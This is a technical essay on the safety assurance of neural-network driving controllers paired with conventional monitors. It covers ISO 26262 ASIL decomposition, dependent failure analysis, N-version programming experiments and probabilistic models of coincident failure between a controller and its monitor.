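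It isn't even clear what ASIL B would mean for a network. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) reviewed the 75 development techniques in the standard's part on software. Some work directly on a network, such as testing values at the edges of the input range. Fault injection also works, because engineers can break connections or change weights at random. Other techniques need adapting. In a walk-through, for example, engineers read the code together, but they learn little from it when the behaviour is stored in weights. Still others don't apply at all, such as the rule against using one variable name for several purposes.

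A company could apply every usable technique and still not know how often the network fails to detect a pedestrian in the rain. Salay and colleagues doubted that more or better training data alone could make the error rate low enough for high ASILs. They recommended requiring fault tolerance instead, such as several pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, or a "safety envelope" that limits the network to behaviour known to be safe.

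CARIAD, Volkswagen's software company, points out that ISO/PAS 8800, a newer specification for AI in road vehicles, doesn't define how an AI system should reach an ASIL. Its paper *Safety Integrity of Machine Learning in Automotive Software* (2025) proposes additional development phases for preparing data, training the model and deploying it. Engineers would test the output of each phase for properties such as robustness, and more effective test methods would earn a higher ASIL. Development teams at Volkswagen already use the method, and one developer says it helped find gaps in the training data. The method makes testing more systematic, but it is a company's proposal and not an agreed route to B(D).

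### What counts as sufficiently independent?

Besides common causes, such as a power supply failure that stops both the planner and the monitor, engineers have to consider *cascading failures*, in which one element's failure makes the other fail. For example, the planner's software might overwrite the monitor's memory.

*Freedom from interference* means that no cascading failure between the elements could violate a safety requirement. Independence also rules out common-cause failures that could do so. Engineers can keep a neural network at QM in two ways. They can decompose the requirement, which requires independence, or they can give the whole requirement to the monitor and fallback from the start, in which case the network mainly has to be free from interference with them.

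*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) comes close to the second approach. Engineers first look for common-cause and cascading failures between the learned component and its monitor, and remove their root causes. They can then treat the learned component as unrelated to safety and develop the monitor to the ASIL the component originally had. The paper still requires the component and monitor to be independent. This is sensible because an error in a shared obstacle map could make the planner fail and hide the failure from the monitor.

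The search for such problems is called *dependent failure analysis*. Engineers look for *initiators*, the root causes that could make more than one element fail, and for *coupling factors*, the shared features or connections through which one cause can affect several elements. They then choose a countermeasure. For a planner and monitor in the same car, part of the analysis might look like this:

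| Initiator | Coupling factor | Possible countermeasure |
|---|---|---|
| The supply voltage drops | Shared power supply | A separate supply for the monitor and brakes |
| The planner gets stuck in a loop | Shared processor | Reserved computing time for the monitor |
| The planner writes to the wrong address | Shared memory | Memory protection in hardware |
| A map omits a barrier | Shared map | A direct measurement by the monitor's own sensor |
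| A compiler introduces an error | Shared development tool | A different compiler, or strong evidence that the shared one is correct |

The second and third rows describe interference. The others describe common causes, which separate memory and reserved computing time would not help with. ISO also accepts a common cause if it leads to a safe state. Losing power might be acceptable in a machine that stops safely by itself, but it rarely is in a car at motorway speed.

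If the elements aren't sufficiently independent, both inherit the original ASIL, so the neural planner would need ASIL D instead of QM. There is no intermediate outcome, such as raising the planner from QM to ASIL A because it shares one camera with the monitor. Engineers can remove the shared part and repeat the analysis.

The industry still finds it difficult to argue that two subsystems are sufficiently independent. *Safetronic 2024*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, reports that a working group on architectures for highly automated driving called independence between subsystems a key challenge and listed how to argue it as a topic for further work. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (2026) cites earlier research on verifying the independence and diversity of redundant subsystems at run time, so that engineers can add new components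 to a car safely. Such a check could presumably detect that two programs had ended up on the same processor, but it would have much more trouble detecting that two networks had learned the same mistake.

### Is a network's mistake a malfunction?

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* (2018) explicitly excludes their *nominal performance*, meaning how well they do their job when nothing is broken. For example, the planner could run exactly as trained, with no bug in its code or fault in its computer, and still mistake a pale trailer for the bright sky behind it, causing the car to hit the trailer.

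This kind of error is a *performance insufficiency*, which falls under a different standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). As Scholz and colleagues explain, engineers applying ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions, such as weather or unusual scenes, that expose a limitation of the design. They judge the remaining risk against acceptance criteria instead of ASILs. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance specific to AI. For example, it links incomplete training data to poor robustness, which in turn leads to wrong outputs. ISO 26262 still applies to the computer and conventional software on which the network runs.

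The driving-systems company Mobileye divides its safety work in a similar way, according to *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* (Driving Vision News). It handles hardware failures and software bugs under ISO 26262. For planning errors, such as misjudging what another driver intends to do, it uses Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, its own rules on matters such as safe distance and right of way.

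The boundary isn't completely sharp. Mislabelled training images are clearly a development mistake, but a scene that nobody thought to collect is harder to classify. Salay and colleagues, writing before ISO 21448 existed, counted a poor training set or network structure as a fault. They argued that the existing failure analysis applied because such a fault has the same effect as most software faults, an incorrect output for some input.

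There is a good case for applying decomposition to performance insufficiencies by analogy. A monitor that brakes while there is still enough distance to stop works the same way whether the planner's command came from a memory fault or from a gap in the training data. The Simplex theorem also applies regardless of the cause. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) recommends this kind of monitor for learned components because engineers then need to place high trust in only a limited part of the system.

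In *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Sari and Reuss (2019) apply decomposition to the whole chain from sensors through perception to decisions. They also propose ways to extend dependent failure analysis to the technological shortcomings that SOTIF covers. Engineers would then look for shared weaknesses as well as shared parts. For example, the planner's camera and the monitor's lidar might have separate power supplies and processors but both perform badly in fog.

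One argument against giving the network a lower requirement is that decomposition requires each element to satisfy the original requirement by itself. Salay and colleagues write that engineers must assume a learned component will fail periodically. A planner known to miss one obstacle in 10,000 doesn't satisfy a requirement to avoid every obstacle, so pairing it with a monitor may not be redundancy as ISO defines it. Defenders can reply that quality management doesn't guarantee fault-free software either, but a possible undiscovered bug is different from an error rate that engineers have already measured.

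The ASIL grades may also lead engineers to do the wrong work. Applying ASIL B coding rules to the software that runs a network will find some bugs but do little about missing training data. The same problem affects the monitor. A radar monitor might ignore stationary objects by design, to avoid braking for bridges and signs. It could meet every ASIL D requirement for its hardware and software and still let the car drive into a parked lorry.

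I think these objections are strong against B(D) + B(D), which relies on the network's grade, and weaker against D(D) + QM(D), where the safety argument depends very little on the network. But D(D) covers only malfunctions of the monitor and fallback, so engineers need a separate argument that neither has a dangerous performance insufficiency.

That separate argument can use the failure budget, with the acceptance criterion as the target T. A better planner helps meet that target, whereas it doesn't count in the ASIL split. But engineers need a value for the miss probability m, which they can't get from any combination of ASILs.

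### The next edition and systems on the road

The 2018 splits remain current, but a revision is under way. The comment period on a working draft of the new edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 9* closed on 3 March 2026. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened ballots on the drafts of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes, and of the hardware part. Both ballots run into early January 2027. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the safety certification company UL, predicted publication sometime in 2027 and listed AI among the topics the new edition needs to cover.

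No maker of a production driving system with a neural planner seems to have published its ASIL decomposition. The closest public example may be the DRIVE AV software in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. NVIDIA says an end-to-end AI system does the core driving, while a parallel "classical safety stack" provides redundancy and guardrails. NVIDIA's diagram of the underlying Halos safety system shows the vehicle's controls receiving either a validated plan from the AI model or a fallback plan. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts of NVIDIA's driving software.

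This closely resembles a Simplex system, but the safety requirement for the neural network can't be determined from the architecture alone. The classical stack could be at D(D) with the AI at QM(D), both could be at B(D), or the engineers could have given the whole requirement to the classical stack without decomposing it. The CLA's system also assists a driver who has to keep supervising it, and a driver's ability to intervene can lower the ASIL before any decomposition.

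## When may the failure probabilities of controller and monitor be multiplied?

The controller's failure rate λ can always be multiplied by the miss probability m, because m is the probability that the monitor misses danger when the controller is failing. Engineers usually want to test the monitor alone and multiply λ by its average miss rate, which is riskier and works only in special cases. Even parts built separately by different people tend to fail in the same situations, so the controller and monitor can fail together a hundred or more times as often as this product predicts.

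If the controller and monitor failed independently, multiplying their failure probabilities would save a lot of testing. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, it takes about 4,600 demands (occasions on which the system has to act) without a failure to show with 99% confidence that a system fails on at most one demand in 1,000. By the same rule, showing a rate of one in a million takes 4.6 million demands. With independence, testing each part on 4,600 demands would support roughly the same claim about the pair. But Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the failure rates life-critical systems need. An experiment long enough to count such rare joint failures would already have tested the pair directly,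 making the multiplication unnecessary.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best evidence about joint failures comes from N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and the computer takes a majority vote of their results. Its supporters assumed that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

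Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program and were told not to discuss it with each other. The program takes a set of radar points, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random cases and compared 241 outputs per case with those of a heavily tested reference program.

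Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed on the same case about 127 times. This happened 1,255 times, and in two cases eight versions failed together.

Some pairs were much worse than that. In a million cases, one version from Virginia failed 323 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures were independent, we would expect about 0.3 shared failures, but the Irvine version failed in all 323 cases where the Virginia version did.

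Programmers at the two universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives a different answer in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification was to blame, since they had rewritten it to fix ambiguities exposed by an earlier experiment at the Research Triangle Institute. They suspected that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone.

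Most of the programmers were students with little work experience, and no program was much longer than 1,000 lines. Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not carry over to other applications. Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment on the same specification with AI coding agents instead of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Those 48 produced 429 joint failures, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was to compute the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal programs, so a different language or AI model is weak evidence that a monitor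 will fail independently.

Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues let three programs vote. The average number of failures per million cases fell from 387 to 131, though it would have fallen below one if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues report that in the 1986 experiment, groups of three were on average ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were less reliable than some single programs. A safety authority has to approve one particular aircraft, so an average like this is of limited use to it.

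### Hard demands are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out why separate development isn't enough. Imagine every program that competent teams might write for some task. The difficulty θ(x) of a demand x is the fraction of those programs that would fail on it. Now pick two of the programs at random. On one particular demand they do fail independently, so the probability that both fail is θ(x)². But nobody knows which demand will come next, so we have to average over all of them, weighted by how often they occur:

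P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The term (E[θ])² is the product of the two failure probabilities. The variance Var(θ) is never negative, and it is zero only if all demands are equally difficult. When one program fails, the demand was probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Both programs in this model come from the same kind of development process. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to channels built by different methods, which is closer to a neural controller and a conventional monitor. Each channel then has its own difficulty function:

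P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the same demands tend to be hard for both channels, and negative if demands that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other.

Suppose 1% of demands are hard. Each channel has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on the others. Each channel then fails on 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³ of all demands, so multiplying the two failure probabilities gives 10⁻⁶. But both channels fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of demands, a hundred times as many. The difference is the covariance between their failures, 9.9×10⁻⁵. If the first channel is a neural controller and the second is its monitor, then m, the probability that the monitor fails when the controller does, is one in ten, although tests of the monitor by itself would give one in 1,000.

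If the 1% of demands that are hard for the monitor were different from the 1% that are hard for the controller, the two would never fail together. Engineers therefore try to make the monitor detect danger differently from the controller. They can't use the difficulty models to check whether they have succeeded, because nobody can measure the difficulty of every demand.

Multiplying the probabilities is safe if one channel has the same failure probability on every demand, because the covariance is then zero, however much the difficulty varies for the other channel (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2004, *The impact of 'difficulty' variation on the probability of coincident failure*). Random hardware breakdowns come close to meeting this condition, but design faults don't. A monitor with a failed processor misses easy and hard cases alike, so engineers can multiply λ by the fraction of time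 the monitor is broken.

Bishop and colleagues also cover the case where engineers know one channel's failure probability for each type of demand but only the average for the other. They assume the worst case, in which the second channel fails only on the types of demand where the first is weakest. Suppose a monitor misses a tenth of dangers in fog and one in 100,000 elsewhere, and fog accounts for one demand in 1,000. Its average miss rate is about 1.1×10⁻⁴. If the controller fails on one demand in 10,000, multiplying the two averages gives a joint failure probability of 1.1×10⁻⁸. But if all the controller's failures happen in fog, the two fail together on 10⁻⁵ of demands, about 900 times the simple product.

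This worst case is safe to use if the two channels are independent within each type of demand. Bishop and colleagues had in mind a nuclear reactor with fewer than 20 types of demand, each defined by the equipment it needed. Such a list would be much harder to draw up for traffic, where "fog" covers anything from haze to almost no visibility.

*The Reliability of Diverse Systems* (Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a gentler bound. It treats development as a process in which each possible fault has some probability of ending up in the finished program. If the most likely fault has a 10% chance of doing so, a pair of separately developed programs fails together, on average, at most a tenth as often as one program fails. This supports a tenfold improvement, where multiplying the two failure probabilities might suggest a thousandfold one. This bound is also an average over all the pairs that might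 have been built.

### When one channel may be perfect

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a way to multiply probabilities without needing the covariance. The idea came from work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant with two systems that can each shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was only that it fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary system is hard-wired and far simpler, and might have no design faults.

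Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it operates. It can have other flaws, as long as they never cause a critical failure. Nobody can be certain that a channel is perfect, so they call such a channel *possibly perfect* and write p_B for the probability that it is not. The complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability p_A. Either channel can make the plant safe by itself, so the system fails only if both fail:

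1. P(system fails) = P(A fails and B fails)
2. ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect), because B can fail only if it is imperfect
3. = P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect), by the rule for conditional probability
4. = P(A fails) × P(B is imperfect), because B's imperfection has no bearing on whether A fails on this demand
5. = p_A × p_B

Line 4 is the step that doesn't hold for two ordinary channels. If we learn that B has *failed on this demand*, the demand is probably hard, so A is more likely to fail too. If we learn only that B is *imperfect*, we know that it would fail on some demand. That is equally true whether the present demand is easy or hard, so it gives us no information about the present demand.

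*Modelling the probability of failure on demand* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) explains the same step with two urns. The first contains a ball for every demand that might occur, and the balls for demands on which A fails are black. The second contains a ball for every program that B's developers might have produced, and the balls for faulty programs are black. Each demand is a draw from the first urn, and writing B was a single draw from the second. There is no reason why one draw should affect the other.

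The bound is very pessimistic because line 2 counts every failure of A as a system failure if B is imperfect, even though an imperfect B might catch 99% of A's failures. But this assumption removes the covariance. We no longer need to know how often an imperfect B fails when A does, because we have assumed that it always does.

The theorem therefore doesn't help when engineers know that the monitor is fallible. In the example with 1% hard demands, B certainly has faults, so p_B = 1 and the bound is p_A, or 10⁻³. The same is true of a neural network monitor with a measured error rate, and of the underwater vehicle's pipeline alarm. For monitors like these, engineers need to estimate m directly under the conditions in which the controller fails, as in the conformal method of Sinha and colleagues.

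### Doubts about the numbers

The theorem assumes that p_A and p_B are known, but they never are. Littlewood and Rushby distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is in the world, so we can't predict the next toss of a coin even if we know the coin is fair. Epistemic uncertainty is in our knowledge. We may not know whether the coin is fair, and more tosses would help us find out. The derivation above deals with aleatory uncertainty. An assessor who has to approve the system also has epistemic uncertainty, which can reintroduce dependence.

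Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the developers understood the requirements. If they did, p_A is 10⁻⁴ and p_B is 10⁻³. If they didn't, both are 0.1. The assessor's average is then about 1.1×10⁻³ for p_A and 2×10⁻³ for p_B, which gives a product of about 2.2×10⁻⁶. But the average of p_A × p_B, which is what matters, is about 10⁻⁴, or 46 times as large. Nearly all of that average comes from the 1% chance of a misunderstanding.

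Littlewood and Rushby argue that such shared problems are the only good reason to link the two beliefs. They see no reason to trust B less if A fails more often on some kinds of demand, since a computer-checked proof of B covers every demand equally. Zhao and colleagues, however, allow that when A fails, an assessor may conclude that the whole problem is difficult and become less confident in B. Littlewood is an author of both papers, so this may be more a change of emphasis than a dispute, but Zhao and colleagues' later view seems safer.

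To deal with shared problems, Littlewood and Rushby gather them into one number, C, the assessor's probability that some fault in the requirements or in a shared mechanism affects both channels. If there is such a fault, they assume that the system is certain to fail, so it contributes C × 1. If there isn't, which has probability 1 − C, the remaining beliefs are independent, and their averages P_A and P_B can be multiplied:

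P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B ≤ C + P_A × P_B

With C = 10⁻⁵ and both P_A and P_B at 10⁻³, the bound is 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁶ = 1.1×10⁻⁵. C accounts for 91% of it. Reducing P_A to 10⁻⁴ would lower the bound only to 1.01×10⁻⁵.

The choice of 10⁻⁵ for C follows a British custom. British assessors often set a *claim limit*, a failure probability below which they won't accept any claim, even if the calculated probability is lower. The limit is typically around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, and guidance for civil nuclear systems recommends 10⁻⁵ for common causes. Littlewood and Rushby think an assessor could plausibly put the common-cause probability as low as 10⁻⁷, but they keep C at 10⁻⁵ so that it also covers any remaining link between the assessor's beliefs.

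They offer two readings of the result. One is that people should be sceptical of claimed failure probabilities far below 10⁻⁵, especially when the claims depend on common causes being extremely rare. The other is that a single number C is too crude for such demanding targets, because it mixes real common causes with an assessor's tangled beliefs.

*Conservative Reasoning about the Probability of Failure on Demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) addresses this problem with bounds that use only the assessor's separate beliefs about each channel. For the simplest bound, the assessor multiplies the failure probabilities claimed for the two channels and adds the doubts about those claims. Someone who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸.

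This puts no limit on the failure probabilities in the other 15% of cases, so it is weaker than it looks. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which an assessor is 95% confident of a low failure probability for each channel and states nothing else. The average failure probability of the system could then be as high as 0.05. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is no worse than 10⁻³ and p_B no worse than 0.1, the upper limit on that average drops to about 5×10⁻⁶. An assessor therefore needs an upper limit they are certain of for each channel, as well as a confident estimate.

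### From reactors to monitors

In a reactor, both channels wait for a demand. A neural controller works all the time and the monitor watches it, so Littlewood and Rushby derive a second version of the theorem that uses rates. In any short interval,

P(controller fails and monitor misses it) ≤ P(controller fails) × P(monitor is imperfect)

for the same reasons as before. Dividing by the length of the interval turns the controller's failure probability into a rate. They then add a term for shared mechanisms such as a common sensor:

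missed-failure rate ≤ M₁ + F_A × P_B1

F_A is the assessor's figure for the controller's failure rate, excluding anything already counted in M₁. P_B1 is the probability that the monitor has a design fault that could make it miss a failure. A separate bound covers false alarms. In the budget formula, F_A replaces λ, P_B1 replaces m, and M₁ is part of the common-cause rate s.

Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible. The worked allocation had λ = 10⁻³ per hour, a target of 10⁻⁷ and a share of 3×10⁻⁸ for missed failures:

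| P_B1 | Missed failures per hour at λ = 10⁻³ | λ that would fit the share of 3×10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁶ per hour |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 3×10⁻⁵ per hour |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ | 3×10⁻⁴ per hour |

Even at the most optimistic value, missed failures alone would use up the entire target. The allocation assumed m = 3×10⁻⁵, which a claim of perfection can't currently support. Even so, a monitor with a P_B1 of 10⁻³ lets the controller fail a thousand times as often as it could without one.

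The calculation also has to include late detection and hardware failure. A monitor that always detects the danger but sometimes does so too late is imperfect, so the evidence for perfection has to cover its worst-case timing. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failure for simplicity, but undetected breakdowns of the earlier monitor, which a technician tested every 100 hours, would add 5×10⁻⁴ to m, five times the most optimistic P_B1.

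The bound for monitors has no C. Littlewood and Rushby argue that it doesn't need one, because the controller follows detailed software requirements while the monitor checks a simple property taken from the safety case, the documented argument that the system is safe. They think the two differ enough for beliefs about them to be independent, and that good design can make M₁ small. This seems optimistic for a neural controller. If the same hazard analysis shaped both the training data and the monitor's property, a hazard the analysis missed is missing from both. An assessor worried about this should increase M₁ or P_B1, and may end up close to a claim limit again.

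### What is the evidence for perfection?

A program that already exists is either perfect or imperfect, so Littlewood and Rushby interpret p_B as the fraction of imperfect programs among all those that the same development process could have produced. In the student experiment, which used an ordinary process, 21 of the 27 versions failed at least once in a million cases, so p_B was roughly 78% or more. With the AI agents, it was 21 out of 48, or 44%. The theorem would be of almost no benefit for a monitor written in the same way. The monitor has to come from a process that produces a faulty program at most once in a hundred or a thousand attempts.

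The main reasons to believe in such a process are that the monitor is very simple and that somebody has proved it correct. Engineers can also generate a monitor automatically from a formal statement of the property it checks, using a method that guarantees the code matches the statement. Testing adds some support, but a single failure invalidates the claim. Littlewood and Rushby don't then allow engineers to fix the fault and carry on. They require a complete replacement of the channel, because the failure shows that its process produces faulty programs.

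Littlewood and Rushby also count the record of aviation software as evidence. Programs developed to the highest assurance levels have rarely caused critical failures, and they think the most likely explanation is that many of these programs have no critical faults. But they concede that nobody has experience in quantifying this. The aviation authorities of Brazil, Europe, the US and Canada don't accept numerical probabilities for development errors in large aircraft, and P_B1 is such a probability. For these aircraft, the theorem can help explain why a level A monitor may accompany a level C controller, as Littlewood and Rushby suggest, but a company couldn't enter P_B1 in its fault tree.

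A proof of correctness doesn't make p_B zero, because it only shows that the program meets its specification. Someone could correctly prove that the earlier car's monitor always brakes in time on a dry road, but the monitor would still be imperfect because the car would hit the obstacle on a wet one. Littlewood and Rushby therefore treat a proof as a reason to lower p_B. The remaining doubt is mostly about the specification and anything the proof left out.

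### Nearly perfect is easier to show

Testing does little to establish that a program is perfect. A program that passes a million tests may be perfect, or it may fail once in a billion demands. In earlier work, Zhao and colleagues found that in the worst case, even an infinite number of successful tests would not increase an assessor's confidence that a program is perfect.

For practical purposes the difference hardly matters, so in 2017 they replaced perfection with *quasi-perfection*. A channel is quasi-perfect if its failure probability per demand is below some tiny number ε. For a reactor protection system that faces about two demands a year for 50 years, an ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failure in its whole life. With p_B now the probability that B is *not* quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

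P(system fails) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

The second term comes from the old theorem. The first covers the case in which B is quasi-perfect and so fails with probability at most ε. Both channels can't fail together more often than B fails, so the probability that both fail is also at most ε, however strongly their failures depend on each other. We can't multiply ε by p_A, because B's few failures might all come on demands where A fails too.

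Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches with illustrative numbers loosely based on the student experiment, including a starting assumption that at least 22% of such programs are perfect. They set ε at 10⁻⁶:

| Demands without a failure | Upper bound on P(B is not perfect) | Upper bound on P(B is not quasi-perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| 100,000 | 76.0% | 74.1% |
| 10 million | 76.0% | 0.014% |

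So tests can support quasi-perfection, but only if there are many more than 1/ε. For a monitor, a demand is a dangerous situation it must recognise. If these arise only when the controller fails, once in 1,000 hours, collecting ten million of them would take ten billion hours of operation. Engineers would have to create them in a simulator and show that the simulated failures resemble real ones, a difficulty that also limited the conformal method.

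The size of ε is also a problem outside nuclear power. A car might meet ten situations an hour in which both the controller and the monitor have to act correctly. To keep the ε term below 3×10⁻⁸ per hour, ε would have to be below 3×10⁻⁹.

Unlike perfection, quasi-perfection holds only for a particular mix of demands. If that mix changes, for example because the controller starts to fail in new ways, the old tests may no longer support the claim that the monitor's failure probability is below ε.

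### A perfect monitor can watch the wrong thing

On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main flight displays went blank. A monitor had received readings that showed the aircraft rolling at more than 40 degrees per second. Its designers had thought such readings impossible unless the data connection was faulty, so the monitor reset the connection. The readings were correct. Littlewood and Rushby stress that the monitor did not fail, because it did exactly what its specification required. The fault was in assuming that implausible readings meant a broken connection.

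They call the match between the monitored property and the real danger *fidelity*, and insist that it can't be part of the probability of perfection. A property such as "the distance to the nearest obstacle is greater than the braking distance" depends on sensors and on a model of the car, so it may describe the danger well in clear weather and badly in snow. Because fidelity varies from one demand to the next, it has an ordinary failure probability, which can depend on the same hard situations that make the controller fail.

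This limits what the theorem can do for a neural controller. Let q be the probability that the monitored property looks fine although the controller is causing danger. The monitor can miss a failure because its logic is faulty or because the property misled it, so

m ≤ P_B1 + q

Engineers can get P_B1 from the monitor's simplicity and the proofs about it. They have to estimate q for situations where the controller fails, as they would for any fallible channel. No proof about the monitor's code will reduce q.

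Choosing a better property to monitor can help keep the monitor independent of the controller. On 8 February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost two engines because the tanks feeding them were empty, although there was plenty of fuel elsewhere on board. The computer that controlled fuel transfers had calculated the right commands but could not send them. A separate monitor checked for low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its signal unless both fuel computers had failed, and it did not classify this fault as a failure. That condition was probably meant to avoid false alarms. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed among the tanks instead. An uneven distribution would have shown up much earlier in the flight and would seldom cause a false alarm, so there would have been no reason to make the monitor's warning depend on whether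 the computers it was checking had failed.

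## What must the monitor and the controller not share?

The monitor and the neural controller should not share anything that can make the controller dangerous and hide the danger from the monitor at the same time. They always share something, even if only the vehicle, so engineers have to find the shared parts, separate the ones they can, and estimate how often the rest will cause the hazard. These estimates make up the common-cause rate s. Car engineers can use dependent failure analysis to find the shared parts. For a neural controller, the places to look first are the sensors, the model of the plant, the computer and the written requirements.

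### Sensors and state estimates

A monitor that takes its list of obstacles from the planner's perception software can't detect an obstacle missing from that list, so m is close to 1 for this kind of failure. If the software misses a parked lorry, the monitor misses it too, even though its calculation is correct for the list it received and its code may come with a proof.

Conventional software can create the same problem. Littlewood and Rushby mention an accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, on 7 October 2008, caused by a poor algorithm for removing spikes from measurements of the angle at which the air met the wing. Airbus uses separately designed software channels in its flight controls, but this algorithm had no such backup. Sensor processing can therefore be a single point of failure in an otherwise diverse system.

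A cleverer monitor can't always make up for a poor sensor. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove a limit that applies to every monitor, whatever algorithm it uses. The limit concerns two states of the plant that call for different decisions, because some command is safe in one and dangerous in the other. In the earlier braking example, a car at 20 m/s could safely accelerate for one more period if the obstacle was at least 36.4 m away. So full acceleration is acceptable at 37 m but not at 36 m. Three numbers matter:

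- **False admission, α:** the probability that the monitor accepts a dangerous command when the car is at 36 m.
- **Lost usefulness, β:** the probability that the monitor refuses full acceleration when the car is at 37 m.
- **Distinguishability, δ:** the total variation distance between the sensor readings at 37 m and those at 36 m. It is 0 if the two states produce the same readings equally often, and 1 if their readings never overlap.

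**Theorem.** α + β + δ ≥ 1.

The proof takes three steps:

1. At 36 m, accepting full acceleration is a false admission, so P(accept, at 36 m) ≤ α.
2. The monitor's decision depends only on the readings, and perhaps on random numbers of its own. Moving the car to 37 m can therefore change the probability of acceptance by at most δ, so P(accept, at 37 m) ≤ α + δ.
3. By the definition of β, P(accept, at 37 m) ≥ 1 − β. Hence 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which is the theorem.

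Suppose the distance sensor has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 m, and the monitor takes one reading. Then δ is 0.38, so α + β is at least 0.62. If engineers hold α to 3×10⁻⁵, the value of m in the worked allocation, the monitor must block full acceleration at 37 m at least 62% of the time.

The theorem gives only a minimum, and the actual figure for this sensor is much higher. To accept the command at 36 m only three times in 100,000, the monitor must require a reading of at least 40 m. The sensor hardly ever gives such a reading when the car is at 37 m, so even the best possible monitor would refuse the command there 99.9% of the time. Refusals become rare (1%) only at about 42.3 m, so a sensor error of 1 m adds more than 6 m to the distance the car needs.

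More readings help, but each one adds less than the one before. Wan and colleagues show that for sensors with normally distributed errors, their upper limit on δ grows only with the square root of the number of readings. Ten independent readings would cut the extra distance in the example from 6.3 m to 2 m. Ten readings through the same dirty lens are not independent, though, and may give little more information than one.

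The theorem's limit is much stricter for the planner and monitor that share an obstacle list. Once the network has missed the lorry, the list is the same as for an empty road, so δ is 0 and α + β is at least 1. A monitor that lets the car drive on empty roads 99% of the time will also let it drive at the undetected lorry at least 99% of the time. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that control theorists already had a version of this extreme case, and add a numerical limit for cases in which the readings only partly separate the two states.

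A machine with weak sensors can still be safe. Engineers may be able to prove at design time that the dangerous state can't occur, for example because a fence keeps obstacles off a track. The monitor can also restrict the controller to commands that are safe in every state consistent with the readings. Holding a steady speed needs only 35.3 m, so the monitor can allow it without determining whether the distance is 36 m or 37 m. If no controller command is safe in all the possible states, the fallback has to take over under the same uncertainty. This is easy if it only has to brake and much harder if it has to steer around something. Wan and colleagues note that a company might instead deliberately accept a small risk, as with a failure budget.

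Restricting commands in this way requires a reliable set of possible states, and engineers can easily make that set too small. If a monitor tracks 13 quantities with a 95% confidence interval for each, and the errors are independent, all 13 true values lie inside their intervals only 51% of the time. Wan and colleagues calculate that each interval must extend 2.89 standard deviations either way, instead of 1.96, to contain all 13 values at least 95% of the time regardless of how the errors depend on one another.

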